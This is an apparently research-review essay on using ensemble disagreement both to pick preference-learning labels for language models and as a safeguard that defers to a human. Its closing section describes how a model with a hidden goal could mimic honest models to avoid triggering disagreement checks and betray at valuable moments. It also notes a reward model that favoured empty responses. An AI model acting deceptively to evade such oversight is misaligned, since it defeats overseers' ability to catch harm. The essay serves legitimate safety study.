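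BALD again did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. The same was true with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, so model size was probably not the main problem.

Melo and colleagues blame much of this on redundant comparisons. The pool covers only about 14,000 posts, with an average of six to seven comparisons each. When the ensemble is unsure how to judge summaries of one post, several comparisons for that post get high scores. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

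Their remedy adds a bonus for unfamiliar posts to the BALD score. The language model turns each post x into a vector with d dimensions, and the score becomes

BALD + β · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d].

Here D(x) is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the posts, and n(x) is the number of already labelled posts no farther from x than that neighbour. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets the size of the bonus. Posts in sparse regions therefore get a larger bonus, which shrinks as their neighbours are labelled. The algorithm updates n(x) after every choice, so it can build a varied batch without retraining the ensemble.

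This rule needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit posts and 68% fewer on a test set of news articles, over five seeds. It also beat PowerBALD, which only adds noise to the scores. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with the larger language models. Both the BALD score and the bonus contributed, so disagreement helped once something else kept the questions varied. Plain BALD also beat random selection on the news articles, but by less.

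This is the best evidence that selection can save real human labels, because people had made all the comparisons. But Melo and colleagues measured how much probability the reward model gave to people's choices, and did not test whether a language model trained with that reward model would write better summaries. They also used 33,083 further labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training, which a project with a small budget would not have. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, since they picked each comparison from a fresh random sample of 16.

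### Asking where the model is most confident

A project can also generate new responses with the model it is training and ask people to compare those. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Instead, the language model has an implicit reward for response y to prompt x,

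r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability of the response under the current model and π₀ is its probability before preference training. Responses that training has made more likely have positive rewards.

Their main rule picks the pairs with the largest gap between the two implicit rewards. The model is most certain about these pairs, so the rule is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. It is meant to find pairs that the model confidently gets wrong, because DPO gives those the most weight. DPO weights each pair by σ(r_loser − r_winner), so a pair with a gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.95 if the model preferred the wrong response and 0.05 if it preferred the right one. A pair with no gap gets 0.5.

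This depends on the model often being wrong, because the average weight of the large-gap pairs exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. If its confidence were accurate, the model would be wrong about 5% of the pairs with a gap of 3, and their average weight would be only 0.09. The rule therefore makes most sense early in training, when the model's implicit preferences are still poor.

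Muldrew and colleagues found modest gains over nine seeds from selecting comparisons instead of sampling them at random. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. On a task of completing film reviews positively, the trained model beat the original 82% of the time with 256 selected comparisons and 76% with 256 random ones. With 768 comparisons, the figures were 90% and 88%. On Reddit summaries, 512 selected comparisons gave a win rate of 60% against human-written summaries, compared with 56% for random ones. Choosing prompts by entropy alone did about as well as random selection.

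Both language models had fewer than a billion parameters. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues later tested the same rule on Reddit summaries with language models of three sizes, updating the model after every batch. The rule clearly reduced the number of comparisons needed at 1 billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion it performed almost the same as choosing pairs at random.

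### A null result with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on four newer models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The rule kept the prompts for which the language model's responses had the highest entropy, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It used no ensemble and did not measure uncertainty about the reward, so the result is only weak evidence about selecting data by ensemble disagreement.

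They trained the models to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions from the UltraFeedback data set. The raters were several reward models and the GPT-5 family, and the same rater that judged the training pairs also compared the trained model with the original. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and rater, with three runs for each. With the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-5 as the rater, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively selected ones, so active selection left the model no better than the original.

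Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. That overhead matters when another model supplies cheap labels. The extra three minutes could be worthwhile if people supplied the labels, but only if the rule reduced the number of comparisons needed.

Oh and colleagues also tested each trained model on standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The active rule's one apparent advantage was that training reduced some models' accuracy on these benchmarks by less. The table shows the win rate in per cent and the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points for Gemma-2B.

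| Task and rater | Random: win rate | Random: benchmarks | Active: win rate | Active: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9 | −9.6 | 75.9 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 78.9 | −12.4 | 97.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 73.6 | +0.3 | 72.7 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | +0.3 | 65.1 | +0.8 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 92.9 | +1.3 | 81.6 | +1.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 70.3 | +1.3 | 68.7 | +0.4 |
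| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 77.3 | +1.2 | 62.1 | +1.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 53.0 | −9.6 | 56.0 | −9.4 |

On harmlessness, random selection led to large losses with two of the four raters, while active selection led to none. But on UltraFeedback with Skywork as the rater, the model lost about the same amount of accuracy with both methods. With random selection and Beaver as the rater, the standard deviation was 16 points, so the average loss of 9.6 points probably comes from one collapsed run out of three. Across all four models, the average loss exceeded nine points in six combinations with random selection and three with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

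The collapses also show that a rising win rate can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the rater, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%. Beaver, a reward model built for safety, apparently scored empty responses higher than many of the original ones.

### Seeking information or seeking the best response

The strongest results for ensembles come from methods that generate many responses to each prompt and use disagreement within the ensemble to choose two of them. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) generated 100 candidates per prompt with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Their epistemic neural network was in practice an ensemble of reward models, because it consisted of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano and its extra random input only chose which of the ten to use.

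They compared four ways of choosing the two responses:

- Passive sampling takes two random responses from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and draws two candidates with probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ). When the temperature τ is low, it nearly always picks candidates with the highest scores.
- Infomax picks the pair for which the predicted preference varies most across the ensemble.
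- Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes its favourite candidate. It then draws networks again until one has a different favourite. After 30 failed attempts, it takes a random candidate instead.

Another reward model, based on the larger Gemini Pro, simulated the human rater. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano to generate 100 responses to each new prompt, picked the one their reward model scored highest, and compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

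Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rates over five seeds. It needed roughly a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive sampling reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that ignored uncertainty, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it, so the gain did not come only from asking about high-scoring responses. Infomax did very well at first, then fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

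An example with two networks and four candidates shows how this can happen. The table gives the reward that each network predicts.

| Network | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Network 1 gives C a 12% chance of beating D, and network 2 gives it 88%. They disagree less about A against B, giving A chances of 73% and 27%. Infomax therefore selects C and D for comparison, even though both networks rank them below A and B. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because one network ranks A first and the other ranks B first. Of the two comparisons, only A against B helps to find the best response.

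Infomax has the same weakness as BALD in the example of the scanned receipt, because it selects comparisons that provide information whether or not the task needs it. This does little harm early in training, when the reward model has learned almost nothing and nearly any comparison helps. Later, Infomax keeps selecting comparisons that refine the reward estimates of responses that would never be chosen.

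The test also suited active selection. To pick the best of 100 responses, a reward model has to tell excellent responses from good ones. Only about 2% of random pairs include a response from the top 1%, so passive sampling collects very few of the comparisons that matter most. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tuned each method's training settings by its performance with the simulated rater, which a project paying for human labels could not afford to do.

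### Training the language model at the same time

The language model in that experiment never changed, so performance could not exceed the best of its 100 responses. Liu and colleagues removed this limit by training the language model along with the ensemble. Their method, SEA, picks the first response by Thompson sampling, then picks the second to maximize the ensemble's uncertainty about which of the two is better.

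SEA needed two to five times fewer comparisons than the same kind of online training with random pairs. It beat random pairs with three different training methods and at all three model sizes, including 6.9 billion parameters, where Muldrew and colleagues' rule no longer did.

That saving comes partly from choosing better questions and partly from training the language model on extra pairs that SEA's ensemble labels without human effort. Liu and colleagues tested the two effects separately on a 1-billion-parameter model. Choosing pairs with the ensemble beat choosing them at random even without the extra training, and the extra training added a further gain.

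In SEA's experiments, whether infomax did worse than double Thompson sampling depended on the purpose. If the raters are users of a live service, every response shown should be good, and double Thompson sampling did best at this while pure uncertainty did worst. If the raters are paid annotators, only the final model matters. In that setting, pure uncertainty beat double Thompson sampling, and SEA's mixed rule beat both. Double Thompson sampling tends to compare two responses of similar quality, so the language model learns less from each comparison.

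### The tenfold saving

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest reduction in preference data so far. Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects, and used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate the human raters.

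They compared four versions of preference training.

| Version | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 comparisons | Random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 comparisons | The pair with the most disagreement among 16 responses |

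The information-directed version used infomax with an ensemble of 100 small networks.

The tenfold saving compares the information-directed version with the offline one, so it combines several changes. One is that the responses come from the latest model, which keeps the comparisons relevant as the model improves. Another is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. When the language model learns from a response, the strength of the update is

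p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that the response beats the alternative, and ε is a small positive number, the nudge. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate or a return to an earlier copy of the model could limit the damage, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

Comparing the information-directed version with the online version shows the effect of selection, because both include the nudge and update equally often. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each brought large gains. However, they report the saving in labels only relative to offline training. The online version with random pairs also did much better than offline training, so selection alone must account for only part of that saving.

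Their examples suggest that some of that saving comes from avoiding pairs of answers that mean the same thing. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Raters have no useful preference to report between equivalent answers, and random selection will sometimes pick such pairs. A simpler rule that avoids similar responses might therefore achieve part of the gain without an ensemble, but none of the four versions tests this.

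Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold reduction. They extrapolated this from the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^−b, which they fitted to the win rates, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. They had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection for offline training extends to 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment used. Small errors in the fitted exponent b would greatly change the projected reduction.

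### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because modern language models have already learned so much in pretraining, and because comparisons between their own fresh responses are informative. This may be part of the explanation, but Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that the selection rule was a bigger factor. On the same task and with the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, an ensemble beat random pairs while the reward-gap rule did not. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from Pythia models, which are older and weaker than the ones Oh and colleagues tested. But Asghari and colleagues' results with a stronger model make it less likely that good pretraining removes the benefit of ensembles.

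Whether the algorithm chooses prompts or responses also matters. In Melo et al.'s fixed pool, BALD could select many questions about the same post. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. drew prompts at random and used disagreement only to choose two responses to each. Random prompts kept their batches varied, much as the bonus for unfamiliar posts did for Melo et al. Both teams also had many more pairs to choose from for each prompt, with 120 pairs among 16 responses and 4,950 among 100.

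The fixed-pool studies also used a different test, which was how well a reward model predicted preferences between typical responses. A random sample of comparisons matches that test well. Studies that generate new responses mostly measured how good the final responses were. Random pairs prepare a reward model less well for this because they rarely include the best responses. An ensemble could therefore help a lot with finding good responses and still add little to average accuracy.

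The baselines also differ. Liu and colleagues and Dwaracherla and colleagues both measured their savings against randomly chosen pairs in the same kind of training, so their results are better estimates of what selection adds than Asghari and colleagues' tenfold figure.

The biggest remaining doubt is whether ensembles that choose between newly generated responses would save as much with human raters, since all their large savings come from experiments with simulated ones. The simulators of Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues were noisy, and Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time. But the noise in both followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward models also assumed. People may be inconsistent in ways that the formula does not describe, and a pair that divides an ensemble may also confuse people.

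On most Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often they worked only as well as 40% fewer simulated comparisons. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were hard to judge.

Even replacing one simulated rater with another can change how methods rank. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the rater instead of a reward model. Muldrew and colleagues' rule now learned quickly but finished behind random pairs. XPO, which encourages the language model to try responses that might be good, had done worse than random pairs in the larger models but now did better. SEA still did best, which makes its advantage more credible, but this test didn't use human labels either.

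## Asking a human when models disagree, as a safeguard

In active learning, a human's answer is useful because the next model learns from it. Some AI safety researchers want to use disagreement between models to stop a system from acting on a mistake. The system keeps several models that all fit the evidence so far. It acts alone if they agree on what to do, and otherwise leaves the decision to a human.

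With this rule, nobody has to know which model is right. If at least one model rejects a harmful action that the others accept, the human can stop it before it happens. If every model accepts the action, the system carries it out.

### One formal version

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) works out the idea for a system that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The system starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It then chooses each action in three steps.

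1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models of a driver remain. One gives braking a probability of 90% and steering 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The system takes each action with the lowest probability either model gives it, so it brakes 60% of the time, steers 10% of the time and asks a human the remaining 30%. If one model gave steering a probability of zero, the system would never steer without asking. A single sound model can therefore stop the system from taking a harmful action without asking, whereas an ordinary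 ensemble averages its members' predictions and can still take the action if the other members give it a high probability.

The key assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list. If its prior weight is w, the chance that the system ever drops it is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as long as the true policy stays on the list, the probability of asking falls towards zero and events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. The second guarantee is weak in practice because the bound falls slowly, roughly with the cube of a logarithm, as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator.

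The toy experiment went much better than the theorems guarantee. The system imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million possible models of the agent. A client quit if the recommendations clearly did not match the client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked an average of 487 questions per run and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, and the system asked a question in about 4% of those. The theorem on questions limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. If all the models started with equal weight, that limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is useless for a run of this length.

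However, the list included the true model by construction, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often infeasible for a real person. A practical version would replace the list with a few trained networks, with no guarantee that any of them is sound.

Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense.

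*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a version of this safeguard for generative models that abstains instead of asking a human. The algorithm draws an output from one of k models at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. With five models and s = 3, it never releases an output that three of them would never produce. But if all five are equally likely to produce a harmful output, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm accepts that output whenever it is drawn.

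The cautious imitator could also restrain a system trained by reinforcement learning. Developers often penalise such a system for straying from a model that imitates human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is a poor reference for this penalty, because the system can exploit odd possibilities that the imitator has not ruled out. The cautious imitator limits the system more strongly, but the paper notes that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

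### Ten harmful actions in a million

Active learning benchmarks measure average accuracy for a given number of labels, while a safeguard has to catch rare harmful cases. Suppose a system takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a human can answer 1,000 questions. The table compares four ways to choose which actions to ask about.

| How the system chooses the 1,000 questions | Harmful actions caught, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
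|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01 | 1% |
| By a score with a rank correlation of 0.36 with error | about 0.6 | about 50% |
| By a ranking that puts half the harmful actions in its top 1,000 | 5 | 100% |
| By disagreement in an ensemble whose members share the error | 0 | 0% |

The 0.36 is the highest correlation that Gleave and Irving measured between disagreement and error in reward models. The estimate in that row assumes that the harmful actions are the ten largest errors, and that disagreement and error follow a bivariate normal distribution after rescaling. That distribution may not hold for errors so far out in the tail. If it does, a disagreement score too weak to save labels would still catch about 60 times as many harmful actions as random checks, but it would miss more than nine in ten of them.

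This benefit would not show up on a benchmark. Correcting five actions in a million raises accuracy by 0.0005 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs in Munjal and colleagues' experiments was at least one point.

Random checks are also a weak test of whether the system is safe. If 1,000 random checks find no harm, the harm rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That still allows 3,000 harmful actions in a million, 300 times the true number of ten in this example. The human would have to check about 260,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those ten.

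This makes the validation paradox described by Lüth and colleagues much worse. A practitioner can check whether active learning helped by labeling a few thousand random examples as a test set. To estimate how many harmful actions the ensemble missed, an operator would need hundreds of thousands of random checks, unless they can deliberately create harmful cases and see whether the ensemble disagrees about them.

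### Two readings of the benchmark record

On the pessimistic reading, weak benchmark results undermine the safeguard. If disagreement reliably marked a model's mistakes, selecting examples by disagreement should beat random selection more consistently on ordinary images and text. Mistakes there are common and the test data resemble the training data, so they should be easier to detect than rare, unfamiliar harms. The results for fine-tuned language models are especially worrying, because ensemble members that share their pretraining also share many of their errors.

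The optimistic reading starts from rare classes, where selection does best, as in the eye disease experiment of Beluch and colleagues.

Some common causes of failure in active learning also matter less for a safeguard. Near-copies in a batch waste labels, but if 20 near-identical actions are all harmful, the human needs to stop every one. Labels are also wasted on questions the model cannot learn to answer, but these may be very good questions for a safeguard to ask, because it uses the human's answer immediately.

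The rare-class results do not carry over completely either. About 19% of the eye images showed serious disease, whereas only 0.001% of the actions in the example above were harmful. The networks had also trained on labelled cases of the disease, but a safeguard may have to catch a kind of harm that was absent from its training data. In most of these experiments, the algorithm could rank the whole pool before choosing. A system that acts in real time must decide whether to ask a human about each action as it comes up, so it needs a threshold, and the right threshold may change in new situations.

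The benchmark results are therefore most useful for judging whether ensemble members make the same mistakes. They provide little evidence about how many rare harms would be caught at a given level of disagreement, so that needs to be tested directly.

### Robots that hand over control

Robotics researchers have tested ensemble disagreement as a safeguard most directly. In a family of methods called DAgger, a robot learns to imitate an expert while the two share control, so the expert also labels situations the robot reaches through its own mistakes. However, the robot could damage something while in control.

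*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the robot act only if it passes two tests. The doubt rule requires the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble to be below a threshold. The discrepancy rule requires the average proposed action to be close to what the expert would do.

The first comparison of the two rules used a simulated pendulum that the robot had to balance upright. The thresholds were set so that both rules let an ensemble of ten networks act in the same share of possible states. The doubt rule let the ensemble act near states the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its proposal matched the expert's by chance.

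Menda and colleagues tested five thresholds for each rule on a simulated two-legged runner, using an ensemble of five models and repeating each setting 100 times. The doubt rule trained a better robot for the same loss of performance while the expert and robot shared control. This is good evidence that disagreement indicates unfamiliar states. But the runner had no defined failure states, so they used its score as a stand-in for safety. They also assume that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, and note that this assumption fails when the expert must often pass close to danger to reach a goal.

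The combined method saves little human effort because it needs the expert's action to compute the discrepancy. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which still uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, describes the expert as providing an action at every time step.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems. The robot asks for help if its ensemble disagrees or if a separate network predicts that the robot will probably fail the task. The second test covers states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment when a gripper has to close on an object. The human chooses how often the robot should ask, and the algorithm sets both thresholds from the states the robot has already visited.

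In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table shows how often it succeeded after training, first alone and then with a human available. The last column counts the human's actions in successful attempts.

| Who or what triggers help | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Human actions per attempt, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement or predicted failure | 73 | 20 | 21.3 |
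| Disagreement only | 49 | 18 | 9.8 |
| Predicted failure only | 49 | 12 | 2.5 |
| The human, who watches throughout | 57 | 20 | 17.1 |

When the robot asked for help based on disagreement alone, it succeeded 18 times out of 20, so disagreement must have flagged many of the states that mattered. The robot did worse when it relied on predicted failure alone, but it also asked for much less help, so the comparison does not show which signal is better for the same amount of help.

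Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, which let the robots decide when to ask for help, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to step in. People also intervened fewer times (7.9 compared with 10.6).

Neither paper's main experiments compare handing control to a human when models disagree with doing so at random. That baseline matters because the peg robot handed over only 1.35 times per successful attempt of about 106 steps. A random rule with the same 1% target would also have handed over about once per attempt, and each handover could last many steps. The robots often fail these tasks without help, so the trials provide little evidence about failures that happen once in 100,000 actions.

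### Agents that ask a mentor

Random asking was hard to beat when researchers did test it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the learned goal matches the intended one only in training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent often jumped over it and kept running.

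Trinh and colleagues let this agent ask a mentor to choose its next action. The mentor was a second agent, trained with coins in random places. They tested seven rules for when to ask, five based on the agent's uncertainty about its action and two based on anomaly detection, each on 1,000 levels. All seven did better than never asking, but asking at random, at the same rate, clearly beat the uncertainty rules and did about as well as the better anomaly detector.

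The uncertainty rules triggered requests for help too late. The agent's uncertainty was low as it passed the coin and rose only at the right-hand wall, where it had always found the coin before. Random requests were spread throughout the level, so some came early enough for the mentor to help.

Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules with access to the test levels to see how much better a rule could do. Both did far better than asking for help at random. The rule given the raw image triggered a request for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and in none when it was not. The rule given only the agent's internal features triggered requests more often when the coin was absent, and had learned to trigger them near ledges instead. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin at all, so no measure of uncertainty built on them could have detected the problem.

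None of these rules used an ensemble. An ensemble might have done better if some members had learned to look for the coin, but all of them would have trained on levels where running right always worked. If they had all learned to run right, they would have agreed even as the agent jumped over the coin, and it would not have asked for help.

The success of asking for help at random times probably doesn't carry over to rare harms either. In CoinRun, the coin was usually out of place, and help at many points could put the agent back on course. When only ten actions in a million are harmful, a randomly timed request for help will almost never coincide with one.

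*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. It tested 23 methods for deciding when an agent should give control to an expert and when it should take control back. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several.

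Like the CoinRun study, this one tested single agents instead of ensembles. It scored methods by average reward minus a penalty for asking, so it could not show whether a method prevents rare disasters. In 10 of the 19 environments, a policy trained with access to the expert and the test environment did substantially better than the simple rules. That policy usually did best using the raw observation rather than the agent's features or action probabilities, which agrees with the CoinRun result.

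### Members trained to disagree

Members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same shortcuts because training favors the simplest rule that fits the data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. A second network with different starting weights may well learn the same shortcut.

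Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, which act as the members of an ensemble. All heads must fit the labelled data. On a second, unlabelled set from the situations the model will face, training penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. EPIG applies the same formula to a pair of labels. Rewarding disagreement instead would work less well, because a head could use the same feature as another and give the opposite answer. The algorithm then requests labels for the examples on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

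Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a network could predict every label correctly from the background alone. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Every method used an ensemble with two members.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
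| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the member that does best on the requested labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Asking for labels where the ordinary ensemble members disagreed hardly helped, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds. Once one head had learned to, a few labels were enough to identify it. The algorithm requested 16 labels by default. On a task that combined handwritten digits with photographs of vehicles, one label for an example where the heads disagreed was enough to pick the better head. Random labels also worked, but the algorithm needed more of them because many fell on examples where the heads agreed.

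This is the strongest evidence that an ensemble can avoid a shared error, but the penalty works only if the unlabelled set includes cases where the two rules give different answers. Here, those cases were waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. If only ten cases in a million separate a safe rule from a harmful one, they will have almost no influence on training. In CoinRun, the designers would need unlabelled images of misplaced coins, so they would already have to suspect the problem or collect data from new levels.

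Lee and colleagues used disagreement only once, to choose a head before using the model. They did not test a system that keeps both heads and queries a human whenever the heads differ. Such a system might query the human constantly, because training pushes the heads to disagree on as much of the unlabelled set as possible.

### Language models that agree and are wrong

Developers can compare answers from different language models, or several answers from the same model, without training an ensemble. Both approaches find many errors but miss some because all the answers agree.

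*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four models from different families and measured how accurate their answers were when all four agreed. Its figures also show how well a safeguard would work if it sent a question to a human whenever the four models did not all agree.

| Test | Questions sent to the human | Share of all errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.5% | about 48% |
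| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 15.0% | about 90% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 46.6% | about 85% |

On MATH-500, a human who checked the 75 of 500 answers on which the models disagreed would see about 20 of the 22 errors, while a random check of the same size would find about three. But at that 15% rate, a million actions would produce 150,000 questions for the human, and even GSM8K's 6.5% rate would produce 65,000. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were correct, so agreement there doesn't justify skipping the human check.

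Repeated answers from one model, like dropout passes through one network, make a weaker committee than separate models do. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked an 8-billion-parameter model each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong (100 of 746). On a harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Asking a doctor only when the answers differ would miss all of these errors.

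Wang and colleagues propose testing the agreement by having the model search for documents that support another answer, then answer again with those documents in view. Wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3–5.5%. With an added check on whether the eight explanations support each other, the system could answer a little over half of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4% but still high for a medical system.

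Most current agents instead decide for themselves when to ask, and they often judge this badly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that an agent needs and gives the agent a tool for asking a human. Models that solved 75–89% of tasks with complete information solved only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. Training with a reward for asking the right questions improved a 32-billion-parameter model, so models can learn this skill at least partly.

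A rule for when to ask a human may work for one model but not another. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. Some overestimated their own accuracy and others underestimated it, and how often they passed a decision to a human did not depend on their size or design. The paper recommends measuring this for each model before using it.

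Human attention is limited too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human and finds that the best time for one agent to ask depends on what the others need. An ensemble that asks too many unimportant questions could therefore delay an important one from another agent.

### A model that hides its intentions

All of these trials involve honest mistakes. A model with a hidden goal could choose to act like the other models in every ordinary case, leaving no disagreement to detect, and misbehave only when it had something to gain. If all the models in an ensemble shared that goal, they might all act on it in the same situation without the human being asked, so a good record of catching honest mistakes would be little reassurance.

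Random checks do not have this weakness if the model cannot predict which actions a human will check. But if the model took ten harmful actions, random checks would have only about a 1% chance of catching any of them.

In theory, Cohen and colleagues' scheme handles such models as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays in the set. Whatever the other models predict, the probability that the system takes an action by itself never exceeds the probability the true model gives that action. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post about the paper, Michael Cohen presents this as a way to limit mesa-optimisers, which are learned models that pursue their own goals.

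In the comments, Paul Christiano asked how many questions such models could force the system to ask. If each harmful model would misbehave at a different moment, each question exposes only one of them, so removing N models takes about N questions. Cohen replied that there is little reason to expect harmful models to misbehave at different moments. Many would misbehave at the same, most valuable moments, and one question would expose them all. Christiano objected that a competent model would not misbehave when it expected the system to ask, so this could not make successful betrayal very unlikely.

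They also disagreed about how many harmful models would start with more weight than the true one. Christiano thought an honest model might well take 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one. A prior that favours short descriptions would then give the honest model 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, since a treacherous model has to both work out what the demonstrator would do and decide when to do something else. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole.

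Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different rule for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that the harmful models have a combined prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ. The system acts without asking the human only if the models on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, so the harmful models cannot have determined the outcome. Christiano agreed that this settles how many questions are needed when the human's choices are deterministic, but he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

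His more practical concern was that training a neural network usually produces one good hypothesis instead of all the plausible ones. Five networks trained the same way may then be versions of the same hypothesis, with no honest model among them whose output would differ. He also questioned whether waiting for a human is always safe, because many well-behaved systems might stop at the same time.

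Researchers disagree about whether training would produce such models. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that the usual case for expecting deception fails for systems trained to imitate humans. That conclusion covers only imitation, but developers also train language models to produce responses that a reward model scores highly.
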